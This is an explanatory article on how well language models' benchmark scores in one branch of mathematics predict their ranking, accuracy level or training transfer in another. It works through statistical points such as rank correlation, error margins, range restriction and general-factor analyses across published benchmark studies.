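# Whether a language model's performance in one area of mathematics predicts its performance in another

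## Three ways one mathematical score can predict another

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing. After further training, it can answer questions and work through problems. Researchers test these models heavily on mathematics, partly because many mathematical answers are clearly right or wrong. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks divide their problems into domains, which are branches of mathematics such as algebra, geometry, number theory or topology (the study of properties that shapes keep when stretched or bent), and their makers publish a score for each domain.

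No benchmark covers all of mathematics. Suppose a model has done well on several hundred algebra problems, and a topologist wants to know whether to use it. She has no topology test, or has one with only six problems, so she must decide what she can infer from the algebra score. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities, treating a good score on one set of mathematics problems as a general ability to reason mathematically. That step requires what psychologists call construct validity, which means grounds for thinking that a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure.

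The algebra score may well be informative, but "predicts" can mean at least three things here, and evidence that a score predicts another in one sense often doesn't show that it does in a different sense.

### Ranking, level and transfer

Someone choosing between two models needs to know whether the one that is better at algebra is also better at topology (ranking). Someone who has already chosen a model and wants to rely on its answers needs to know whether, if it is right 90% of the time in algebra, it is right about as often in topology (level). A developer deciding what to train on needs to know how training in one domain changes performance in another (transfer).

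An invented example shows how far apart ranking and level can lie.

| Model | Algebra (% correct) | Topology (% correct) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The three models rank in the same order in both areas, so anyone who picked Model C for its algebra score would also have picked the best of the three for topology. But every model scores 40 points lower in topology, and Model C falls from 80% correct to 40%. Scores can also stay almost the same while the order reverses, as when three models score 79, 80 and 81 in algebra and 81, 80 and 79 in topology. The reversal hardly matters in this case because the scores are so close.

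The table contains no information about transfer. If a developer trained Model A on algebra until it scored 80, its topology score might rise to 40, in line with the pattern across the three models, but it might also stay at 20 or fall. Model C may be good at both subjects because it is larger or because its makers trained it on both, rather than because learning algebra improved its topology.

The three questions need different evidence. Ranking requires scores from many models in both domains and a measure of how well the two orders agree. For level, the natural evidence is a domain profile, which sets a model's scores in several domains side by side. A 40-point drop in topology could mean that the models are worse at topology or that the topology problems were harder. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which the models themselves write the problems, cautions against reading the differences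 between domains as an intrinsic ranking of mathematical fields, since they probably reflect the kinds of problems that models tend to produce in each. Human results on the same problems give some indication of their difficulty. So does item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a problem's difficulty separately from the ability of whoever attempts it. The distinction may not matter to the topologist in practice, because if her own problems resemble the harder set, she faces the 40-point drop under either explanation.

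Measuring transfer requires an experiment in which researchers test a model in both domains, train it in one, and test it again. The training usually takes one of two forms. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, often worked solutions. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), for instance, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues collected almost 6,000 research-level questions, had one model answer them, and trained a much smaller model on those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. This is easiest when a computer can do the scoring, which is one reason a test's format matters.

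### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A final answer is the easiest thing to score. The problem has one correct result, such as a number or a formula, and a program compares the model's result with it. ArXivMath, a benchmark that Dekoninck and colleagues maintain as part of their MathArena platform, works this way with questions from new research papers. A language model screens the papers' abstracts, discards about 95% of them, and writes a question from the full text of each remaining paper. Another automated pass checks that each question is complete and has only one answer, and a person reviews what is left. The team makes a new edition nearly every month because a model trained on the problems could score well from memory.

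The weakness of the format is that a model can reach the correct answer without a correct argument. The answer to one ArXivMath question is an exact constant in graph theory, 3/7. Some models found it by constructing the right graph, and their final answers were correct even though none of them gave a valid proof that no other graph needs a larger constant.

When the argument itself matters, people can grade the proofs. For *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote a marking scheme for competition problems that gave credit for partial progress, and two independent judges then graded each anonymised solution. This is slow and expensive, and judges can disagree. On *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level proof problems, pairs of graders gave the same overall mark from 0 to 3 in 56.2% of cases and came within one point of each other in 89.6%.

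Proofs written in Lean don't need a judge to grade them. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and a problem counts as solved only if the check succeeds. Using Lean limits which problems a benchmark can include. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of open conjectures scored with Lean, includes only conjectures that can be stated with the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics, or with short additions to them. For ArXivLean, MathArena's Lean benchmark, a reviewer keeps only statements whose proofs someone could reasonably write out in Lean.

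Such restrictions affect some areas of mathematics more than others. In the editions that Dekoninck and colleagues describe, 50.9% of the ArXivLean problems come from papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, while geometry and topology make up the largest group in ArXivMath, at 30.6%. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate collection of unsolved problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. It says that the need for a checkable result gives the collection a "constructive bent" towards concrete objects and algorithms, and excludes many important questions. A model's topology score therefore covers only the topology that fits the test's format. If the algebra problems require final answers and the topology problems require proofs, the gap between the two scores reflects differences in both subject and task.

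### What makes a problem an algebra problem

A person or a program also has to assign each problem to a domain. Research papers have an official scheme, the Mathematics Subject Classification, with some sixty main headings. The American Mathematical Society requires exactly one primary code for each item, based on its principal contribution, and allows secondary codes for the rest. *MSC-180* (2025), a Lean-style benchmark, takes its domains from 60 of these headings. Other benchmarks use a paper's category on the preprint server arXiv or follow the chapters of competition handbooks.

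Many problems belong to more than one area of mathematics. One example is counting the ways to paint the faces of a cube in three colours, where two paintings are the same if a rotation turns one into the other. This is a counting problem about a geometric solid, and the standard solution uses group theory, a part of algebra. Professional classifiers have the same difficulty assigning whole papers to one area. *POS Tagging and its Applications for Mathematics* (2014), which deals with the reviewing database zbMATH, calls the classification codes subjective within a certain range, and gives the example of studying the stability of a control system that obeys differential equations.

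Language models increasingly do the labelling, and their labels are no less debatable. *Using General Large Language Models to Classify Mathematical Documents* (2024) lists 22 cases in which a chatbot's primary code was not among the codes on arXiv. In one case, arXiv listed the paper under ordered structures and the chatbot put it under graph theory. Neither label is necessarily wrong. *Big-Math* (2025), a large training collection, sorts its problems under two schemes, and the same problem can be grouped with rather different problems in each.

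Some problems belong to more than one domain, and benchmark makers handle this overlap in two ways. The first is to give each problem a single label. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 open problems in mathematics and physics, does this, so some of its "topology" problems will be largely algebra, which tends to make the two scores look more alike than the subjects are. The second is to allow several labels. In *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), the model GPT-4o assigned up to three domains to each of 4,428 competition problems. When a model solves a problem with two labels, its score rises in both domains, so the scores agree a little simply because they share problems.

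### Rank correlation

The standard measure of agreement between two orders is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses each model's rank within a domain instead of its score. With no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two domains and the sum is over all n models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

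In the table above every d is zero, so the coefficient is 1. It would still be 1 if all the topology scores were 5 points lower or the gaps between models were ten times smaller, because it depends only on the order of the models. Some researchers instead report Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and measures how close they lie to a straight line. That is also 1 for the table, because the two scores differ by the same 40 points for every model. A high correlation of either kind therefore shows that models rank similarly in the two areas, but not how high they score.

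The coefficient is less reliable with few models. Swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5 with three models, but only to 0.9 with five. Three models will also fall into the same order by luck one time in six. The coefficient also depends on the choice of models, since it tends to fall when they are all of similar strength (range restriction).

### Sampling error

A domain score is an estimate, even with perfect labels and perfect scoring. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the problems in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar problems. The model's average on the test is then an estimate of its average over the pool. For right-or-wrong answers, the typical difference between the two averages, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of problems. The 95% margin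 is 1.96 standard errors in either direction.

If a model gets 80% on 25 algebra problems, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/25), or 8 points, and the margin of error is about 16 points, giving a range of 64% to 96%. If it also scores around 80% on 25 topology problems, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(8² + 8²), a little over 11 points, and the margin of error is about 22. A model equally good at both could score 90% in one domain and 70% in the other. Reducing the margin on the difference to 5 points would take nearly 500 problems in each domain.

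Few benchmarks have anything like that. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that the research-level benchmark FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. They advise against the simple formula for samples this small. If a model solves 25 out of 25 problems, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is absurd. Near the top of the scale, the interval can also run past 100%, as does one that Dekoninck and colleagues report, from 91.7% to 101.3%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is roughly 87% to 100% for 25 out of 25, and 61% to 91% for 20 out of 25.

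Running each problem several times averages out the luck of individual attempts but not the luck of which problems are in the test. In Miller's example, where the model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, four attempts per problem cut the variance (the square of the standard error) in half, while four times as many problems would cut it to a quarter. Balunovic and colleagues count each of their four answers per question as a separate trial when calculating accuracy margins, a practice Miller advises against.

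Problems from the same source also provide less information than an equal number of independent problems. The standard correction multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of problems per source and r measures how similar the results within a source are. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school-level word problems from a collection in which each template has many variants. With 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, it varied by 9.2 points. Domain scores are especially vulnerable to this effect. In a one-week snapshot of *LemmaBench* (2026), which takes its problems from new research articles, all 22 category theory problems come from a single article, and so do all six in geometric topology.

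One advantage of ranking over level is that two models can take the same test. The same problems are mostly hard for both, so part of the luck cancels. If both score about 80% on 25 problems and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is 16 points, rather than 22 with no correlation. One model tested in two domains faces different problems, so the luck doesn't cancel.

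That still leaves a lot of noise in a ranking. If the true success rates of Models A and B in the table are 20% and 30% in topology, and their successes are independent, then A will tie or beat B on a 25-problem test about one time in four. Short tests can therefore rank models differently in two domains even when their true order is the same in both, so the rank correlation between two short domain tests will usually be lower than the one between the underlying abilities.

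## Scores on contest and course problems, domain by domain

Many domain profiles rest on 15 or 20 problems per domain, too few to tell a real weakness from an unlucky choice of problems. *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* (Kuang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses eight test sets, covering four fields at two levels of difficulty, with between 1,058 and 1,505 problems in each. If the problems are independent, the margin of error on a score is about 3 points at most, so chance can't explain the larger gaps in the results.

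### Four fields at two levels of difficulty

The problems come from existing collections, including GSM8K (primary-school word problems), Chinese university entrance exams, olympiads, the AIME (an American contest for strong secondary-school students) and more advanced material. Text templates and a language model sorted the problems into algebra, geometry, analysis (the theory behind calculus) and topology, with the language model giving weight to any original label. The scheme has no category for number theory, combinatorics or probability, so its "algebra" may be much broader than a mathematician's. Templates also split each field into an easier and a harder set, using each problem's source and any existing difficulty rating. A program compared each model's final answer with the correct one.

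Kuang and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Thirteen are open models, which anyone can download and run, and most of these are small and specialise in mathematics. The team ran the other five through their makers' services and counts them as commercial. They are o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and R1 from DeepSeek. The table gives the percentage of hard problems the models solved.

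| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Analysis | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 87.1 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| R1 | 80.9 | 78.0 | 68.2 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.0 | 39.0 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 36.3 | 53.2 | 49.4 |
| Average of the 13 open models | 42.8 | 39.3 | 41.8 | 33.6 |

Kuang and colleagues conclude that models tend to be stronger in algebra and analysis than in geometry and topology. The open models fit this pattern, especially on the easier problems, where they averaged 60% in algebra, 48% in analysis, 43% in geometry and 33% in topology. The commercial models fit it less well. On hard problems, o1, R1 and Gemini all scored lowest in analysis, and R1 scored highest in topology.

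Differences between models matter more than the average pattern when predicting a model's score in a domain. The commercial models scored 13 points lower on average in hard topology than in hard algebra. Subtracting 13 points from the algebra score would have predicted the topology score about right for Claude and Gemini, but badly for the other three. In topology, o1 scored 38 points lower, GPT-4o 1 point lower and R1 2 points higher.

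Some entries for the open models are doubtful. For the smaller of the two InternLM2 models, one table in the paper lists 31.4% in hard geometry and 41.5% in hard analysis, and another reverses the two numbers. For a small Qwen2.5-Math model, a later table repeats the topology scores in the geometry columns.

### Weaker in geometry, or given harder geometry problems

Nobody has matched the domains for difficulty, so none of these scores can show whether a model is worse at geometry or was just given harder geometry problems.

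Kuang and colleagues tried to match difficulty levels across fields, but their topology results show how hard that is. In algebra, the open models averaged 60% on the easier set and 43% on the harder one. In topology they averaged 33% and 34%, and half of all 18 models scored higher on the "hard" problems than on the "easy" ones. The team suggests that some of the hard topology problems resemble patterns the models learned in training. Whatever the reason, the "easy" problems are not equally difficult in the two fields, and there is little reason to think the "hard" ones are.

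A model's scores in the same domain can also differ widely between two tests. *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 models on two problem sets from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One has 100 problems that need careful reasoning but little computation. The other has 150 contest-style problems, from secondary-school to doctoral level. Both sets use seven subject labels. If a problem has several labels, a correct answer counts in full for each subject.

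OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 81.0% in number theory on the first set and 40.0% on the second. On the first set, its scores in geometry, number theory, probability and combinatorics ranged from 68.8% to 92.9%. Its score therefore differed more between the two sets of number theory problems (41 points) than between any two of these subjects on the first set (at most 24 points).

Scores vary even more from problem to problem. Of the ten problems that the models found hardest in the 100-problem set, six are labeled algebra and three number theory. Algebra may lead only because it makes up most of the set, but the range within one domain can still be wide. GPT-5 solved four in five of the number theory problems. No model solved the hardest problem in the set, which is also number theory, so a domain average is a poor guide to results on the hardest problems.

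On the contest set, Wei and colleagues found lower accuracy when the answer was a symbolic expression than when it was a number. A domain whose answers are mostly expressions will look weaker for that reason alone.

*AI4Math* (Peñaloza Perez, Lopez Orozco and colleagues, 2025) names geometry, combinatorics and probability as the domains that remained hard for all six models the team tested. The benchmark has 105 university-level problems in seven domains, about 15 in each. Students from Latin America wrote the problems in Spanish at a two-day event, and the team tested the models on both the originals and English translations.

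The ranking of the domains depends heavily on the language of the problems. When the models received the English problems with no further instructions, they averaged 33% in geometry, the lowest of the seven domains, and 76% in algebra, the highest. On the Spanish originals, they averaged 64% in geometry, the second highest, and 48% in algebra, the second lowest. GPT-4o's geometry score rose from 7% in English to 67% in Spanish. The mathematics is the same in both versions, and for five of the six models the overall score did not differ significantly between them.

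Language could have some effect, but mixed-up labels may better explain such a large reshuffle. The paper's benchmark description lists 15 problems in algebra and 14 in combinatorics, while its results tables list 14 in algebra and 15 in combinatorics.

How the students chose their problems also affected the scores. They earned a point whenever GPT-4o failed on one of their problems during the event, and the organisers flagged problems it solved easily for revision or removal. A low score in a domain may partly mean that the students in that domain were good at finding GPT-4o's weaknesses.

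Two of the four sample problems in the paper also have wrong reference answers. One asks for the weight of the largest cylinder that can be cut from a solid sphere of weight p. The paper gives 3p/(4√2), about 0.53p, but a cylinder whose height is 2/√3 times the sphere's radius weighs p/√3, about 0.58p. The other asks for the total area of two squares side by side on the diameter of a semicircle of diameter 10, each with one corner at the centre and one on the arc. The paper gives 40, but each square has a diagonal of 5 and an area of 12.5, so the total is 25. In a domain with 15 problems, one such error lowers the score of a model that answers everything correctly by about 7 points.

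### Whether the models keep their order

Differences in difficulty between fields distort models' rankings less than their scores, since every model faces the same problems. Kuang and colleagues publish enough scores to calculate how well the models' ranking in one field agrees with their ranking in another.

The five commercial models rank differently on hard algebra and hard analysis. From best to worst, the order in algebra is o1, R1, Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o, and in analysis it is R1, Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, o1.

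| Model | Rank in algebra | Rank in analysis | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| R1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences between the five models' ranks in algebra and analysis add up to 22, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 22)/(5 × 24), or −0.1. The best model at algebra was the worst at analysis. The same calculation for algebra and geometry gives 0.7.

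The rankings of the 13 open models are much more consistent across fields. On hard problems, the rank correlation of their scores is 0.84 between algebra and analysis, 0.83 between algebra and geometry, and 0.54 between algebra and topology.

Five models are too few to show much. Even if their rankings in two fields were unrelated, the correlation would be 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. One unusual model can also change the result greatly. Removing o1 raises the correlation between algebra and analysis from −0.1 to 0.8.

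o1's results look odd. The model solved 87.1% of the hard algebra problems, more than any other model, but only 46.9% of the hard analysis problems, while Qwen2.5-Math, a far smaller model, solved 66.5% of them. On the easier analysis problems, o1 solved 59.3% and Qwen2.5-Math solved 67.7%. Each set has more than 1,000 problems, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these gaps.

o1's apparent weakness in analysis may be real, or it may come from the scoring. The scoring program looked for an exact match with the reference answer, and the same expression in analysis can often be written in several forms. Kuang and colleagues compared the program's grades with human grades on 20 problems from each test set and found almost complete agreement, but only for Gemini and Qwen2.5-Math. They would have missed the problem if o1 tended to write its analysis answers in an unexpected form.

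### Range restriction

Correlations can be high in one group of models and low in another for a more general reason. Suppose a model's score in a domain is the sum of its overall strength, which is the same in every domain, and a part specific to that domain. Suppose also that the specific parts vary equally in the two domains being compared, and are unrelated to each other and to overall strength.

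Overall strength is then the only thing the two scores share, so their covariance is the variance of overall strength. Each score on its own has a variance equal to the sum of the two parts' variances. Pearson's correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

r = var(overall) / (var(overall) + var(specific)).

If the standard deviation across the models is 20 points for overall strength and 8 for the specific part, then r = 400/(400 + 64), or 0.86. Among only the leading models, the standard deviation of overall strength might be 4 points. If the specific part varies as much as before, r falls to 16/(16 + 64), or 0.2. The correlation falls because the comparison leaves out the weak models, whose contrast with the strong ones had made it high, so the low figure isn't evidence that the leading models' abilities are less connected.

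Sampling error also lowers the correlations because it adds to the domain-specific part of the scores. With 25 problems per domain and a standard error of 8 points, the two correlations would fall to 0.76 and 0.11.

Among the open models in *Atomic Thinking*, scores in different domains are less correlated when the models are closer in overall ability. Average scores on hard problems have a standard deviation of 10.2 points across all 13 models, but only 2.7 across the eight weakest. The rank correlation between algebra and analysis falls from 0.84 for all 13 to 0.52 for those eight, and the one between algebra and geometry falls from 0.83 to 0.26. Swapping the two doubtful InternLM2 scores changes the correlations for the eight to 0.40 for analysis and 0.48 for geometry, which is still a clear drop for both.

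A restricted range does not explain the low correlation among the commercial models. Their average scores on hard problems have a standard deviation of 11.5 points, slightly more than that of the open models. The correlation is low because o1's profile is uneven, which makes the specific part of the formula larger.

A large lead in one domain is therefore a much better guide to which model will lead in another than a small one is. In the results of Peñaloza Perez and colleagues, three models (OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 and V3) scored between 63% and 77% overall on the English problems without further instructions, and the other three scored between 35% and 40%. In all seven domains, each of the stronger three did at least as well as each of the weaker three, and the same is true on the Spanish problems. Mislabelled domains would not affect this result, because all six models answered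 the same problems in each row of the table.

Within the stronger group, the order changes with the domain. R1 beat o3-mini in English algebra, 93% to 86%, but trailed it in English geometry, 47% to 80%.

The leaders on the 100-problem set of Wei and colleagues were also close together: GPT-5 scored 81%, Alibaba's Qwen3 79% and xAI's Grok 4 75%. But in number theory, GPT-5 scored 81.0% and Grok 4 only 52.4%. These percentages are consistent with 17 and 11 correct answers out of 21. If so, the two models solved equally many of the other 79 problems, and number theory accounts for the entire six-point gap in their overall scores.

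The gap of 29 percentage points is only six problems, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if GPT-5 solved every problem that Grok 4 did and six more, two equally good models that differed on six problems would have all six go to the same model about 3% of the time. With seven subjects and several pairs of models, one or two such gaps should appear by chance.

Qwen3 led in geometry on the first set, with 75.0% to GPT-5's 68.8%. Those scores would fit 12 and 11 correct answers out of 16, and a difference of one problem is little basis for choosing a model for geometry. On the contest set, Grok 4 had the best geometry score. In number theory, GPT-5 led Qwen3 on both sets.

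### Contests where models make almost no errors

A ceiling on the scores also restricts their range. Once most models score near 100%, the test hardly shows differences in their overall strength, though these may be large on harder problems. Some well-known benchmarks had already reached this point in 2025. Wei and colleagues list scores for 12 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Eleven scored at least 90%, and GPT-5 reached 99.4%. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-5 reached 99.6%, but the weakest model in the table scored only 19.3%, so the contest still distinguished between the weaker models.

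The same report includes correlations with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on which no model in the table scored above 26.5%. The correlation was 0.87 for the 2025 AIME and only 0.49 for MATH-500, on which the models' scores no longer differed much.

By 2026 the leading models were close to perfect scores on this kind of contest. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V3.2 on 80 problems from the AIME and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, the contests that lead up to it. They assigned each problem to one of five domains and left out geometry problems that depend on a diagram. When asked for one solution per problem, each model solved between 76 and 80. The problems date from 2016 to 2025 and their solutions are online, so the models may have seen some of them in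 training.

Together, the four models gave only eight wrong answers in 320 attempts. Six were in combinatorics, all on the same three problems. Every model solved every problem in number theory and probability, so the models are tied in both domains and a rank correlation between the two can't be calculated. On these contests, a leading model that scores close to 100% in one domain does so in nearly all the others, but this may not hold on harder problems.

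Yang and colleagues therefore looked for differences that accuracy no longer shows. They asked each model to solve every problem in as many distinct ways as it could, and compared its solutions with 217 methods they had found in human solutions on the website Art of Problem Solving.

One of the problems is to find how many different towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One method is to count the arrangements of all nine cubes, which gives 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260, and then remove the last cube from each. This doesn't change the count, because each tower of eight leaves exactly one possible ninth cube. Another method is to add the number of towers that leave out a red cube (280), a blue cube (420) and a green cube (560). Solutions that differ only in algebra or wording count as the same method.

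Two language models matched the answers to the known methods, and people settled the cases where the two models disagreed. The table's last column shows the share of known methods that at least one of the four models found.

| Domain | Problems | Wrong answers when asked for one solution | Known methods | Methods found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 14 | 1 of 56 | 37 | 97.3% |
| Number theory | 15 | 0 of 60 | 45 | 82.2% |
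| Probability | 16 | 0 of 64 | 39 | 82.1% |
| Combinatorics | 19 | 6 of 76 | 43 | 74.4% |
| Geometry | 16 | 1 of 64 | 53 | 71.7% |

Accuracy was almost the same in algebra and geometry, but all four models found a smaller share of the known methods in geometry. Gemini found 78% of them in algebra and 64% in geometry. Claude found 73% and 30%, which placed it second of the four in algebra and last in geometry.

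This could mean that the models' command of geometry is narrower than their accuracy suggests, and that they would struggle sooner when the usual method fails. The study doesn't test that, and part of the gap may arise because geometry problems have more known methods. The human solutions contain 3.3 methods per geometry problem and 2.6 per algebra problem, and a model that stops after two or three methods will cover less of a longer list. List length can't explain all the differences between domains, though, because the models covered more of the list in number theory, which has 3.0 methods per problem, than in combinatorics, which has only 2.3.

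In combinatorics, the models also found 20 valid methods that were not on the human list, compared with seven in geometry and three in algebra. Their low coverage of the combinatorics list is therefore partly due to finding different methods, not only to finding fewer. A single request also understates what a model can do. Repeating the exercise twice more on 20 of the problems raised DeepSeek's total from 28 to 38 of the 55 known methods, and Gemini's from 35 to 39.

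Asking for several methods also changed one model's accuracy, mostly in one domain. Claude solved all 16 geometry problems when Yang and colleagues asked for one solution. When they asked for several, it gave no correct answer to four of the 16, although one correct attempt would have been enough to count. Its algebra score stayed the same. A model's relative performance across domains can therefore depend on what the user asks for, even when its scores are close to perfect.

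## Correlations between benchmarks across many models

The rank correlations in Kuang and colleagues' results come from 18 models and one collection of problems. Other researchers have compared far more models, but on whole benchmarks instead of branches of mathematics. Their results show how often a model that leads on a mathematics test also leads on tests of coding or science. Predicting coding or science performance from mathematics performance ought to be harder than predicting topology performance from algebra performance.

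### Mathematics tests against other tests

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks in its database. It kept only benchmarks that had at least five tested models in common with every other benchmark in the set, and sorted them by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary and as 15 in its account of the analysis.)

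The gap between those two medians is small. Kearns describes two conditions that a set of mathematics tests should meet before anyone treats them as measuring mathematical ability. Scores on the tests should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If a model's MATH score predicted its FrontierMath score no better than its score on a geography quiz did, there would be no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Epoch's medians easily meet the first condition but only narrowly meet the second, although the 0.79 covers same-category pairs in every category, not just mathematics.

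Both medians are probably too high for someone choosing among current models because, as Epoch warns, models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. One of its benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Such a wide range of ability raises correlations, the opposite of the effect of range restriction. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for its ranking to differ from others.

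### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on the others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, influenced all the scores. Factor analysis grew out of this idea. Researchers now apply it to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

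The first step is to rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. The simplest version of the method then assumes that

z = λf + e,

where z is a model's score on a benchmark, f is its position on the general factor, and e is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. The factor also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to e. The number λ is the benchmark's loading, which equals the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. Its square is the share of the variance in that benchmark's scores that the factor accounts for.

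Nobody can observe f directly, so a program estimates the loadings by finding the values that best reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. In this model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) fitted such a model to the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks.

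| Benchmark | Main content | Loading | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 89 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 0.926 | 86 |
| SciCode | Scientific coding | 0.922 | 85 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77 |
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 0.870 | 76 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 | 74 |
| Terminal Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.834 | 70 |
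| MMLU Pro | Questions in many subjects | 0.825 | 68 |
| τ-Bench | Customer service | 0.818 | 67 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult questions | 0.768 | 59 |

The factor explains 75% of the variance, which is the average of the last column. To decide how many factors to keep, the team used parallel analysis, which compares the factors in the real data with those in random data of the same size. Only one factor was larger than expected by chance.

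The AIME is the only purely mathematical test of the ten. Multiplying its loading by that of LiveCodeBench (0.870 × 0.926) implies a correlation of 0.81 between contest mathematics and coding. That is high for two such different tasks, but individual models can differ from the factor's predictions by more than "75% of the variance" suggests. The factor leaves 24% of the variance in AIME scores unexplained, so the typical prediction error is the square root of 0.24, or 0.49, times the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation were 20 points, guessing the average for every model would typically be wrong by about 20 points, and predicting from each model's exact position on the factor would still be wrong by about 10.

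The factor also depends on which tests go into the analysis. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but the correlation was only 0.09 for one test, which asks for the missing piece of a visual pattern. That figure is very uncertain with so few models. Still, performance on a test can apparently have little to do with what the usual benchmarks share, and scores on ten benchmarks that include no topology test can't rule that out for topology.

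Earlier studies found broadly similar patterns. Kearns credits Burnell and colleagues (2023) with the first factor analysis of language models. They analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH both loaded on reasoning, as did tests unrelated to mathematics. The three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance.

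### Principal components and release dates

The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which found that one component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which, unlike factor analysis, has no separate term for what is specific to each benchmark. Each component is a weighted sum of the rescaled scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component is the sum that varies most across the models, the second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

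A simple case shows what the percentages mean. If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component gives them equal weights, and its share of the total variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

With five benchmarks, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance when the benchmarks are unrelated, 60% when the correlation r between each pair is 0.5, and 90% when r is 0.875. In the one-factor model, the factor's share of the variance equals r, so the same five benchmarks would give 50% instead of 60% when r is 0.5. The percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. Kearns points out that principal component analysis in effect treats all the variance as shared, including the part that comes from errors in a single test.

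Krakauer's benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH, a coding test, a general knowledge test and GPQA Diamond. Newer models scored higher on all five, and release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. He therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on each model's distance from the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but the correlations between benchmarks all remained positive and averaged 0.71. So a model that scores above the trend for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on the others too. For someone comparing models of about the same age, this is stronger evidence than the 90% from the original analysis.

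Two of the five benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, are mathematical, but they are less alike than one might expect. After Krakauer removed the first component from the original scores, what remained of the MATH scores had a correlation of 0.59 with what remained of the scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test. What remained of the GSM8K scores instead correlated with what remained of the coding test scores, at 0.53. He interprets the first pair as reasoning and the second as the execution of routine steps.

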